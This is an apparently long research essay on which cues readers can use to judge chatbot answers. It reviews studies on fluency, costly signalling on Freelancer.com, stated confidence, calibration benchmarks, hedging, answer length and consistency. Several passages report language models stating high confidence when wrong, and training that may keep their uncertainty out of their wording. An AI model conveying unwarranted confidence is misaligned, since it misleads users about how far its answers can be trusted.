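Experience can reverse the link between ease and belief. Unkelbach (2007) first showed participants statements they knew to be true or false, such as that a day has 24 hours. One group saw the true statements in colours that were easy to read and the false ones in colours that were hard to read. Another group saw the reverse. Both groups then judged obscure claims about, for example, how cactuses reproduce. The first group believed more of the easy-to-read claims, and the second believed more of the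 hard-to-read ones. The reversal carried over to repetition, so people who had learned that readable print went with falsehood also became suspicious of statements they had seen before.

Unkelbach concluded that people normally trust statements that are easy to process because experience has taught them that such statements tend to be true. If so, experience with language models could teach them otherwise. But his participants knew which training statements were true, and someone who asks a chatbot an unfamiliar question usually doesn't know whether the answer is true.

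### Why good writing signals ability

A writer's skill is informative for a different reason, which economists call costly signalling, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's work in 1973. Suppose a careful job application raises a worker's expected earnings by $2. An able worker, who quickly sees what the job involves, can write one with $1 worth of time, while a weaker worker would need $3 worth. Only the able worker gains by writing one, so an employer who picks the careful application gets the able worker, even if the writing itself has no value for the job.

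The signal works because a careful application costs one worker more than the other. If a language model cuts the cost to five cents for both, both will send careful applications, and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

The best measurements of this come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers from around the world apply with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They had a language model score proposals on nine criteria. Five measured tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job post and understood the goal. The other four measured more general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal got no points for it if it was nearly identical to another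 by the same worker. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers valued the tailoring, but the general qualities, taken together, had no detectable value. A worker can polish one letter and send it to fifty employers, so even without AI, polish was weak evidence of the effort behind any one application.

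Small differences in effort were enough to make a tailored proposal a useful signal. Workers spent less than a minute and a half on the average application, including reading the job post. But the same worker wrote more tailored proposals when spending longer on them, and workers who spent longer were more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a tailored proposal with one click. Proposals written with it later scored an average of 11.9 out of 18, more than twice the average before ChatGPT. The table compares the whole market before ChatGPT with the months after late March 2024.

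| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Higher chance of a five-star result per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

Proposal scores varied more than before, so the proposals hadn't all come to look alike. But the differences no longer measurably predicted how the job would turn out. For proposals written with the tool, more time spent was even associated with lower scores.

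The last two rows correspond to the two sides of the lens model. The cue's validity fell to roughly zero, while employers' use of it fell by only 42%. Employers seem to have kept relying on the cue after it stopped predicting good work. The evidence on validity is more limited, though, because it covers only workers who were hired, 1,659 of them in the later period.

Galdin and Silbert also estimated how losing the signal would affect hiring. They built a mathematical model of the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without written proposals, the extreme case in which writing carries no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

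### How employers responded

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of the same tool using more than 5 million applications from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it most helped workers who had previously written generic letters.

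After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that employers start with applicants) fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for those written without it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, but others must have come from people who wrote their own and now got less credit for it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so they gave less weight to tailoring in every letter.

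This happened within the first month. Most employers on the site hire for one-off projects, so few could have learned from bad results. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may have heard about AI or noticed an unusual number of polished letters. Those who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with 28% for other employers, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like. People can lower their trust in a cue without feedback if they have some idea of why it has stopped working, as with the fame of Chernobyl.

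Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs and reviews and are harder to fake. The link between these scores and callbacks grew 22% stronger. The shares of jobs that employers filled and workers completed didn't noticeably change, but these shares don't measure whether employers hired the best applicants. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can observe, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. If that is right, reputation can't replace most of the lost information, and relying on it puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

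### When AI makes the signal sharper

Cheap writing doesn't have to destroy information. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, describe the quality of a pitch as a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

An evaluator sees only the total and wants to infer the sender's expertise from it. In the model, all senders end up making the same effort, so the result depends on who gets the boost. A boost unrelated to expertise adds noise. If the boost goes mainly to non-experts, it closes the gap between them and experts that evaluators were relying on. But if experts gain much more than others, the gap widens and evaluators can identify experts more easily.

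In one example, expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the AI boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, the pitch accounts for 50% of the variation in expertise. With a boost unrelated to expertise, this falls to 25%. If the covariance between boost and expertise is 1, meaning that experts tend to gain a good deal more, the figure is 67%. AI makes the pitch more informative once the covariance passes about 0.62.

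Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or business pitches. Each person wrote two pitches in a field they knew and two in a field they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to improve the text. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing whether ChatGPT had been available.

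*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports that evaluators were 4% to 9% less accurate at judging expertise when the people writing the pitches had access to ChatGPT. Pitches got slightly better ratings, and the ratings varied less. Evaluators put the average chance of expertise at 45% in both conditions, so they weren't simply taken in. But they found it harder to tell experts from non-experts, and were willing to pay 6% to 9% more for further evidence, such as a background check.

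The loss is small and depends on how one measures it. The 4% and 9% come from logarithms of two measures, the uncertainty in evaluators' judgments and their squared error. The plain squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could easily be chance. Evaluators were also poor at the task to begin with, so there was little information for ChatGPT to remove. Half of the pitches came from experts, so answering "50%" every time would have beaten the evaluators, with an error of 0.25. Across both conditions, evaluators rated 36% of the experts' pitches and 32% of the non-experts' as more than 60% likely to come from an expert, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15.

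The predicted exception occurred. ChatGPT helped non-experts more than experts among writers from English-speaking countries, but it helped experts more among writers from other countries, possibly because they knew the English terms of their field and could steer the tool better. Evaluators may also have judged this second group more accurately when it had ChatGPT, although the result was statistically significant on only one of two measures.

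### From job applicants to chatbots

In all three studies, the reader wants to learn about a person, and the AI hides differences in ability that the person would otherwise reveal. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction wants to evaluate the answer itself, since no applicant wrote it. The percentages from Freelancer.com therefore don't measure how far people overrate chatbots.

The reasoning about effort also applies to language models, since a model can phrase a false claim as smoothly as a true one. Similar to the condition that Cowgill and colleagues found, fluency would still help readers judge a claim if a model wrote noticeably better when it was right. But current models write almost everything in clear, grammatical prose, which leaves little room for such a difference.

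Employers could switch from letters to reputation because applicants have different reputations. This works less well for choosing between a model's answers, since they all share the model's reputation. Like a certificate, that reputation can't help anyone tell which answer to trust.

Even when the prose is uniformly smooth, some answers still feel easier to read than others because the reader already knows the subject or has heard the claim before. That feeling can be a useful guide to whether a claim is true if the claim is familiar because many people in a position to know have repeated it, which is the situation Reber and Unkelbach have in mind, but not if it is familiar only because the same chatbot made it earlier.

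Familiarity is also a poor guard against popular errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) lists the repetition of widespread misconceptions as one kind of mistake that models make. Models pick these misconceptions up from human writing, and readers have often met them in the same sort of writing. When a model repeats one, the answer will feel right to these readers, and they may count the model and their own memory as two independent sources.

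### Do readers miss more errors in fluent answers?

People probably do trust a language model's answers more when they are well written, but the direct evidence is weak. Oliveira and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible.

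This fits the idea that people rely more on style when checking becomes tiring. But the researchers deliberately changed the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, and they didn't vary fluency separately. Harder material or tired evaluators could have caused the same drift even if the answers had been clumsily written.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), gives another reason for concern. A search engine returns several documents for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot merges its material into one smooth answer. The reader never sees that the sources disagreed, and so has less reason to check. This is plausible, but it concerns the format of the answer more than the quality of the sentences, since it would also apply to a badly written summary.

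Hard-to-read text can also hide mistakes. This may have happened in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, but the bugs in that study make it weak evidence. People may not check something because it is too difficult, or because it seems too easy to need checking.

A better test would take a set of right and wrong answers and show each one in a smooth version to some readers and a clumsy version to others. The test must include right answers because a count of missed errors can't show by itself whether smooth prose makes readers worse off. Suppose readers accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when the prose is clumsy, and 80% and 50% when it is smooth. They would miss more errors with smooth prose, but if 90% of the answers were right, they would also judge more answers correctly overall (77% against 69%) because they would reject fewer right ones.

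### Does any feature of style still predict error?

Almost all of a model's answers have correct grammar and tidy paragraphs, so these qualities don't help readers judge which answers to trust. The next section covers answer length, which does vary, along with confidence.

Lapses in fluency, such as a garbled sentence or a sudden change of terminology, might be more common where a model has little to go on, so they could be a sign of error. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and lapses occur in 1% of its wrong answers and 0.2% of its right ones. An answer with a lapse would then have a 36% chance of being wrong, which is a good reason to check it. But only about 1 answer in 360 would contain a lapse, and 99% of the wrong answers would have none.

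Tailoring may be more useful, if readers treat its absence as a warning sign. The person who asked the question knows its details and can see whether the answer deals with them, even without knowing the right answer. If someone mentions living in Portugal and gets general advice about income tax, something has gone wrong. The presence of tailoring is much weaker evidence that an answer is good. Freelancer.com's tool could work the details of any job post into a letter in seconds, and a chatbot can just as easily mention Portugal while getting Portuguese tax law wrong.

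Raters can see clumsy or generic prose even when they can't check the facts, so preference training is likely to remove the bad prose sooner than the errors that came with it. Researchers would therefore have to measure any link between bad prose and errors separately for each model, and again after each update.

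## Stated confidence and the length of explanations

Stated confidence is a more direct cue than good prose. An adviser who says "I'm 90% sure" is claiming that such answers are right nine times out of ten, and anyone who keeps count can test that claim. Psychologists call the adviser well calibrated if it is true.

### How people use an adviser's confidence

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more and, in the last experiment, had called more stocks correctly. But extra confidence doesn't produce extra correct calls, because if a stock rises, an adviser who said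 70% and one who said 95% were both correct. Price and Stone concluded that people use a "confidence heuristic", assuming that the more confident adviser is better informed.

People can judge a source better when they see its mistakes. In two experiments reported in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun, 2008), participants chose between two witnesses who gave contradictory accounts of a car accident. Whom they believed depended on whether a witness had been confident when right and hesitant when wrong, rather than on confidence or accuracy alone. According to the "calibration hypothesis", people start by assuming that confidence is justified and drop the assumption when they learn otherwise.

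Both accounts seem to be right, under different conditions. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs and let them revise each guess after hearing from an adviser. The advisers were either very sure (95% on average) or unsure (30%), and either right or wrong five times in a row. When 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs, confidence slightly raised the credibility of accurate advisers and lowered that of inaccurate ones. On a five-point scale, confident but wrong advisers scored 2.23 for credibility, while unsure but wrong ones scored 2.84.

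In a second study of 377 participants, some learned for free whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some could pay to find out. The table shows how far participants moved from their first guess towards the advice, where 100% means fully adopting the advice.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
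| For a price | 77% | 54% |

When feedback was free, an adviser's accuracy mattered much more than their confidence, whose effect could easily have been chance. Without feedback, people followed confident advisers more than unsure ones. People who had to pay for feedback usually went without it, since it cost one lottery ticket and a photograph could earn them at most two. Confidence also discouraged checking, as only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one.

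Chatbot users are usually in a similar position to the last two groups, so a confident wrong answer can harm them both by persuading them and by making it seem unnecessary to check.

People can be more willing to follow advice when it states its uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 experiments with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted sports results and then saw a forecast from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as a total of 45 points. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one experiment, people who saw the range followed the advice more often, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

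Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an exact prediction of an uncertain event may not be credible, and that a range shows people when their own guess is unreasonable. Giving a sensible range also takes some knowledge, unlike just saying "I'm not sure". A chatbot might therefore lose little trust by expressing its uncertainty in an informative way.

### Where a model's confidence shows

A language model computes probabilities as it writes, and researchers can read them if the developer provides access. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the model's probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and "D". For an open question, they can use the probabilities of the words in the answer, or ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of "true". Users rarely see these probabilities, but they see wording such as "probably" or "certainly", and they can ask for a number. *Metacognition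 and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, argues that these differences in method help explain why studies disagree about whether models can tell what they are likely to get wrong.

There are two common ways to score confidence of any kind. The first, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

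Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 65% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The second score, the area under the curve (AUC), measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The confident tone in the first section's table, which had a likelihood ratio of 2, would score 0.70.

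A model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC, which measures discrimination between right and wrong answers, is 0.5, no better than chance. Readers can use that 80% to judge how far to trust the model in general, but not to find its errors. Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding which answers to check, because readers can learn to subtract ten points if a model's confidence is always ten points too high, but they can't correct for confidence that never varies.

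### How accurate are stated numbers?

Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with chatbots on predictions of American football games. ChatGPT estimated its overall score accurately, Google's Bard slightly overestimated its own, and people slightly underestimated theirs. For all of them, confidence in individual predictions was only weakly related to accuracy, with associations of 0.05 to 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

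The researchers later added other tasks, including Oscar predictions, guessing what a drawing showed, and trivia from private data. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society interview, Cash and Oppenheimer explain that the models were about as overconfident as people overall. The models were perhaps slightly better than people at giving higher confidence to their right answers, though neither group was good at it.

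People had one advantage, which was that they estimated their scores more accurately after a task than before it, even without feedback, because they had noticed how hard the task was. The models' estimates did not improve. Gemini, Bard's successor, predicted that it would identify about 12 of 20 drawings, identified one, and then estimated that it had identified 16.

The tasks were deliberately unusual ones whose answers a model couldn't look up, and the models are now old. But Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* notes that the team collected its data over two years, so the overconfidence at least lasted through several updates.

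In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people.

In one of their tests, the model is given a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses how old the person will be at death, and states the chance that the guess is within a set number of years. The true chance comes from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34% on average, and the true figure was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true figure was 92%. Stated confidence like this is most misleading on hard questions, where readers most need a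 warning.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this test. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models. This result may overstate how well they know their own limits, because a model can tell how hard each question is from the question itself. It can state lower confidence for a one-year margin than for a 20-year one without knowing where its own knowledge runs out.

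Newer models differ widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Each model's score was the average squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer (0.105) who had internet access and a minute per question. But five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models tested.

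This score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A quarter of the questions had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models tended to state about 25% confidence on these. They can evidently signal ignorance when they clearly can't answer a question, but that is easier than recognising when they have got an ordinary question wrong.

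The latest measurements, from September 2026, are in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). Leading models from six companies answered 41 finance questions from a folder of documents, three times each. The table uses the paper's counts for two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, when the folder held only relevant documents.

| | GPT-5.6-sol | Fable 5 |
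|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 123 | 102 | 110 |
| Right answers with stated confidence of 90 or more | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong answers with stated confidence of 90 or more | 100% | 38% |
| Likelihood ratio of such confidence | 1.0 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right 83% of the time. All of its stated confidence levels were between 90% and 100%, so a high one didn't help identify its 21 errors. Fable 5's stated confidence was useful, since only 5% of its answers at 90% or above were wrong, compared with 31% of those below 90%.

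When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence below 90 for five answers, four of which were wrong. But it stated 90 or more for another 22 wrong answers. Low confidence from this model would therefore be a good reason to check an answer, but users would still need to check the answers with high confidence.

The study is small, and Fable 5's ratio depends on just 13 wrong answers. The grading program also marked some correct answers wrong because of their phrasing. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the cluttered folder had a stated confidence of at least 80, but this falls to about half after Sánchez's provisional regrading. The contrast between the two models probably matters more than the exact figures, because it shows that two leading models of the same period can differ in whether their stated confidence means anything.

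### Does the wording predict accuracy?

Most people don't ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they have only its wording to go on. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared the different forms of confidence on the same factual questions. They trained a small model on human ratings of hedged sentences to turn phrases like "I guess the answer is" into numbers. The table shows the AUC for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose internal probabilities researchers can read. SimpleQA is the hardest of the three question sets.

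| Form of confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of ordinary answers | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Stated number | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Probabilities of the answer's words | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

On the hardest questions, the wording of ordinary answers did no better than chance, while the stated number did fairly well on all three sets. GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern on NQ-Open and PopQA, where its wording scored 0.54 and 0.57 and its stated numbers scored 0.74 and 0.79. Its wording did much better on SimpleQA (0.76), perhaps because the researchers counted refusals to answer as zero confidence.

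The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes two possible reasons why models sound sure when they are wrong. The model may have no internal signal that the answer is doubtful, or it may have one that training to please people keeps out of the text. The figures for gpt-oss-120b suggest that the model has at least some of this information but leaves it out of its ordinary wording, whether or not training to please people is the cause.

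Reading a model's internal probabilities doesn't always work either. When Tao and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence, the AUC was only 0.49 to 0.56. Michael and colleagues found that the confidence levels GPT-4o and two Llama models stated were about as well calibrated as their internal probabilities, or slightly better. But these models had reasoned in writing first, and once the text contains "the answer should be C", the probability of "C" is bound to be high.

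Small models seem to lose more of their internal information about whether an answer is right when they state their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, right or wrong, even though their internal probabilities separate right from wrong much better. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the internal signals for accuracy and for stated confidence are unrelated. That would explain how a model can have information about its likely errors and still state 95% confidence every time.

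### Why hedging can fail as a cue

Readers can't rely on hedges to warn them of errors if chatbots rarely hedge. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, which asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer. Even if all the hedged answers were wrong, almost 90% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

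Preference training probably contributes to this. Ulmer and colleagues cite work showing that reward models score plain statements above emphatic ones and can give hedged statements negative scores. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also discourage models from expressing uncertainty, as discussed in a later section.

People also hedge for reasons other than doubt, such as to be polite, to defer to a superior or to avoid blame, and a model trained on their writing can pick up the habit. Ulmer and colleagues asked six models the same 250 trivia questions while giving them different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Depending on the model and the role, the match between wording and accuracy ranged from perfect to reversed, with the model hedging its right answers and sounding confident about its wrong ones. The models, which included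 GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are no longer current.

Readers might still learn to interpret a particular model's hedges if a word like "perhaps" always stood for the same level of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and Cohan estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by generating more answers and counting how many contradicted it. They then averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase on 11 sets of questions.

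The models' phrases were a weak guide to their confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average confidence behind different phrases varied by only about 8% of the mean, so if the typical phrase went with 80% confidence, most others would be within six or seven points of it. The confidence behind a given phrase also varied with the subject. Estimates of GPT-5's confidence for each phrase, based on one set of questions, were off by an average of 11 points on new questions of the same kind and 26 points on a different set.

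Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When unhedged sentences were left out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user can perhaps learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it chooses "likely" or "possibly".

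Even if a model expressed confidence consistently, readers would disagree about what its words mean. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also take "possible" to mean a higher chance when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two are equally common. Tao and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 10,000 hedged sentences and kept only the ratings close to the average for the intended level of confidence, which left just 1,622 sentences with three or more ratings. Careless raters account for some of the dropped ratings, but probably not all.

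### What readers take from a model's explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models convey their internal confidence to readers. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions, along with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and history, while GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal probabilities varied widely, which made the sets harder than usual, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

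One group of 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The other 179 read explanations that the researchers had told the models to write in a sure, somewhat sure or unsure tone. The last row under each measure gives the results for explanations whose tone matched the model's internal probability.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
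| Model's internal probability | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the model's score and its readers' score the calibration gap or the discrimination gap, depending on the measure. With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. On the multiple-choice questions, the calibration gap arose mostly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

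The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three. For comparison, a yes-or-no cue that accompanies 59% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones has an AUC of 0.59 and a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. A cue that accompanies 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones has an AUC of 0.75 and a ratio of 3. The models' internal probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the readers.

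Readers were most confident when an explanation included "I am sure", less confident with "I am somewhat sure" and much less confident still with "I am not sure". Matching the tone to the model's internal probability therefore closed about 65% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4o mini, the readers' calibration error also fell below the model's own.

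Participants saw the tones at random, and the researchers then kept only the ratings where tone and probability happened to agree, so nobody in the experiment used a system that matched its tone in this way. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "unsure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649, which closes a little over a third of the gap. The benefit looks real but smaller than in the table. A further experiment, with 81 people and a different way of rewriting the explanations, gave similar improvements with the same kind of selection.

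Wording that matched the model's confidence helped people see which answers were doubtful, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because few of them knew the subjects well enough to improve on the model. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also picked an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning is useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

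All three models are old, so the sizes of the gaps may be different in current models. How people respond to "I am not sure" has probably changed much less.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why models' explanations sound more confident than their internal probabilities justify. One is that raters prefer confident explanations, so preference training makes them more common. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it, even if another answer was almost as likely.

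### Answer length

The length of a person's explanation is some evidence of knowledge, because people who are bluffing soon run out of things to say. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether readers apply the same rule to models. The long explanations in their experiment had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, stated only the answer and how sure the model was.

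People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC for making this distinction was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no real difference.

This shows how people use length, but not how well length predicts accuracy in everyday answers. The researchers fixed each answer before asking the model to explain it at a given length, so length could not have indicated accuracy in their experiment. When no length is specified, a model might write more on topics that its training data covered well, in which case longer explanations would suggest a more accurate answer, or it might write more on difficult questions, which would have the opposite effect. The relationship could differ between models, and a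 developer can change it by training or instructing a model to be brief.

Readers have more reason to doubt length as a cue when an answer is long because someone asked for detail. The request doesn't make the main answer more likely to be right, and it adds claims that could be wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 36%. The longer answer may well contain more true claims, but a reader who believes all of it because it is long will also accept more errors.

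## Consistency within and between answers

Most people take a contradiction as a sign that a source is unreliable, and a longer answer has more room for contradictions. Consistency can also mean that a source gives the same answer when asked again, keeps to its answer when challenged, or agrees with other sources. These four kinds of consistency have different causes in a language model. Someone who reads a single answer can see only whether it contradicts itself.

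### Inconsistent witnesses

Much of the evidence about people comes from research on eyewitnesses. In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999), potential jurors thought the strongest sign that a witness is wrong was a statement that conflicts with an earlier one.

Fisher, Vrij and Leins (2013), in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?*, review experiments that tested this belief. People watched an event such as a filmed robbery, then answered questions about it within half an hour and again up to two weeks later. In one experiment, 95% of the details that witnesses reported the same way both times were right, compared with 49% of contradictory details. Part of that gap is a matter of logic, since a witness who describes the robber as clean-shaven and later as bearded must be wrong at least once. Details that came up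 only in the second interview were right 87% of the time, so adding details to an account is much less suspect than contradicting it.

Contradictions were a poor guide to the rest of a witness's testimony. Witnesses who often contradicted themselves were almost as accurate overall as those who rarely did, with correlations mostly between 0 and 0.35. In the 1999 study, no single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variation in overall accuracy. Fisher and colleagues think this is because people remember the parts of an event almost independently, so a mistake about the beard reveals little about the gun. CREST's guide for interviewers, *When does inconsistency matter*, advises them to work out what type of inconsistency they are dealing with before judging accuracy. It refers readers to *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (Fisher, Brewer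 and Mitchell, 2009).

Consistency matters for experts too, but it isn't enough. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed an index of expertise for use when nobody knows the right answers. A judge scores high by responding differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. They call both qualities necessary for expertise. But the index doesn't measure accuracy, so a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high would also score very well.

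### Contradictions within an answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to contradictions, explanations and sources. They had 308 American adults answer eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta was right half the time. Participants didn't know this and got no feedback on their own answers. The last row of the table averages their accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

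| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Theta's right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Adopted Theta's wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' own accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to adopt an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to adopt right answers and less likely to adopt wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which helped the participants who opened them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none.

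Participants adopted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The percentages would probably differ for everyday questions.

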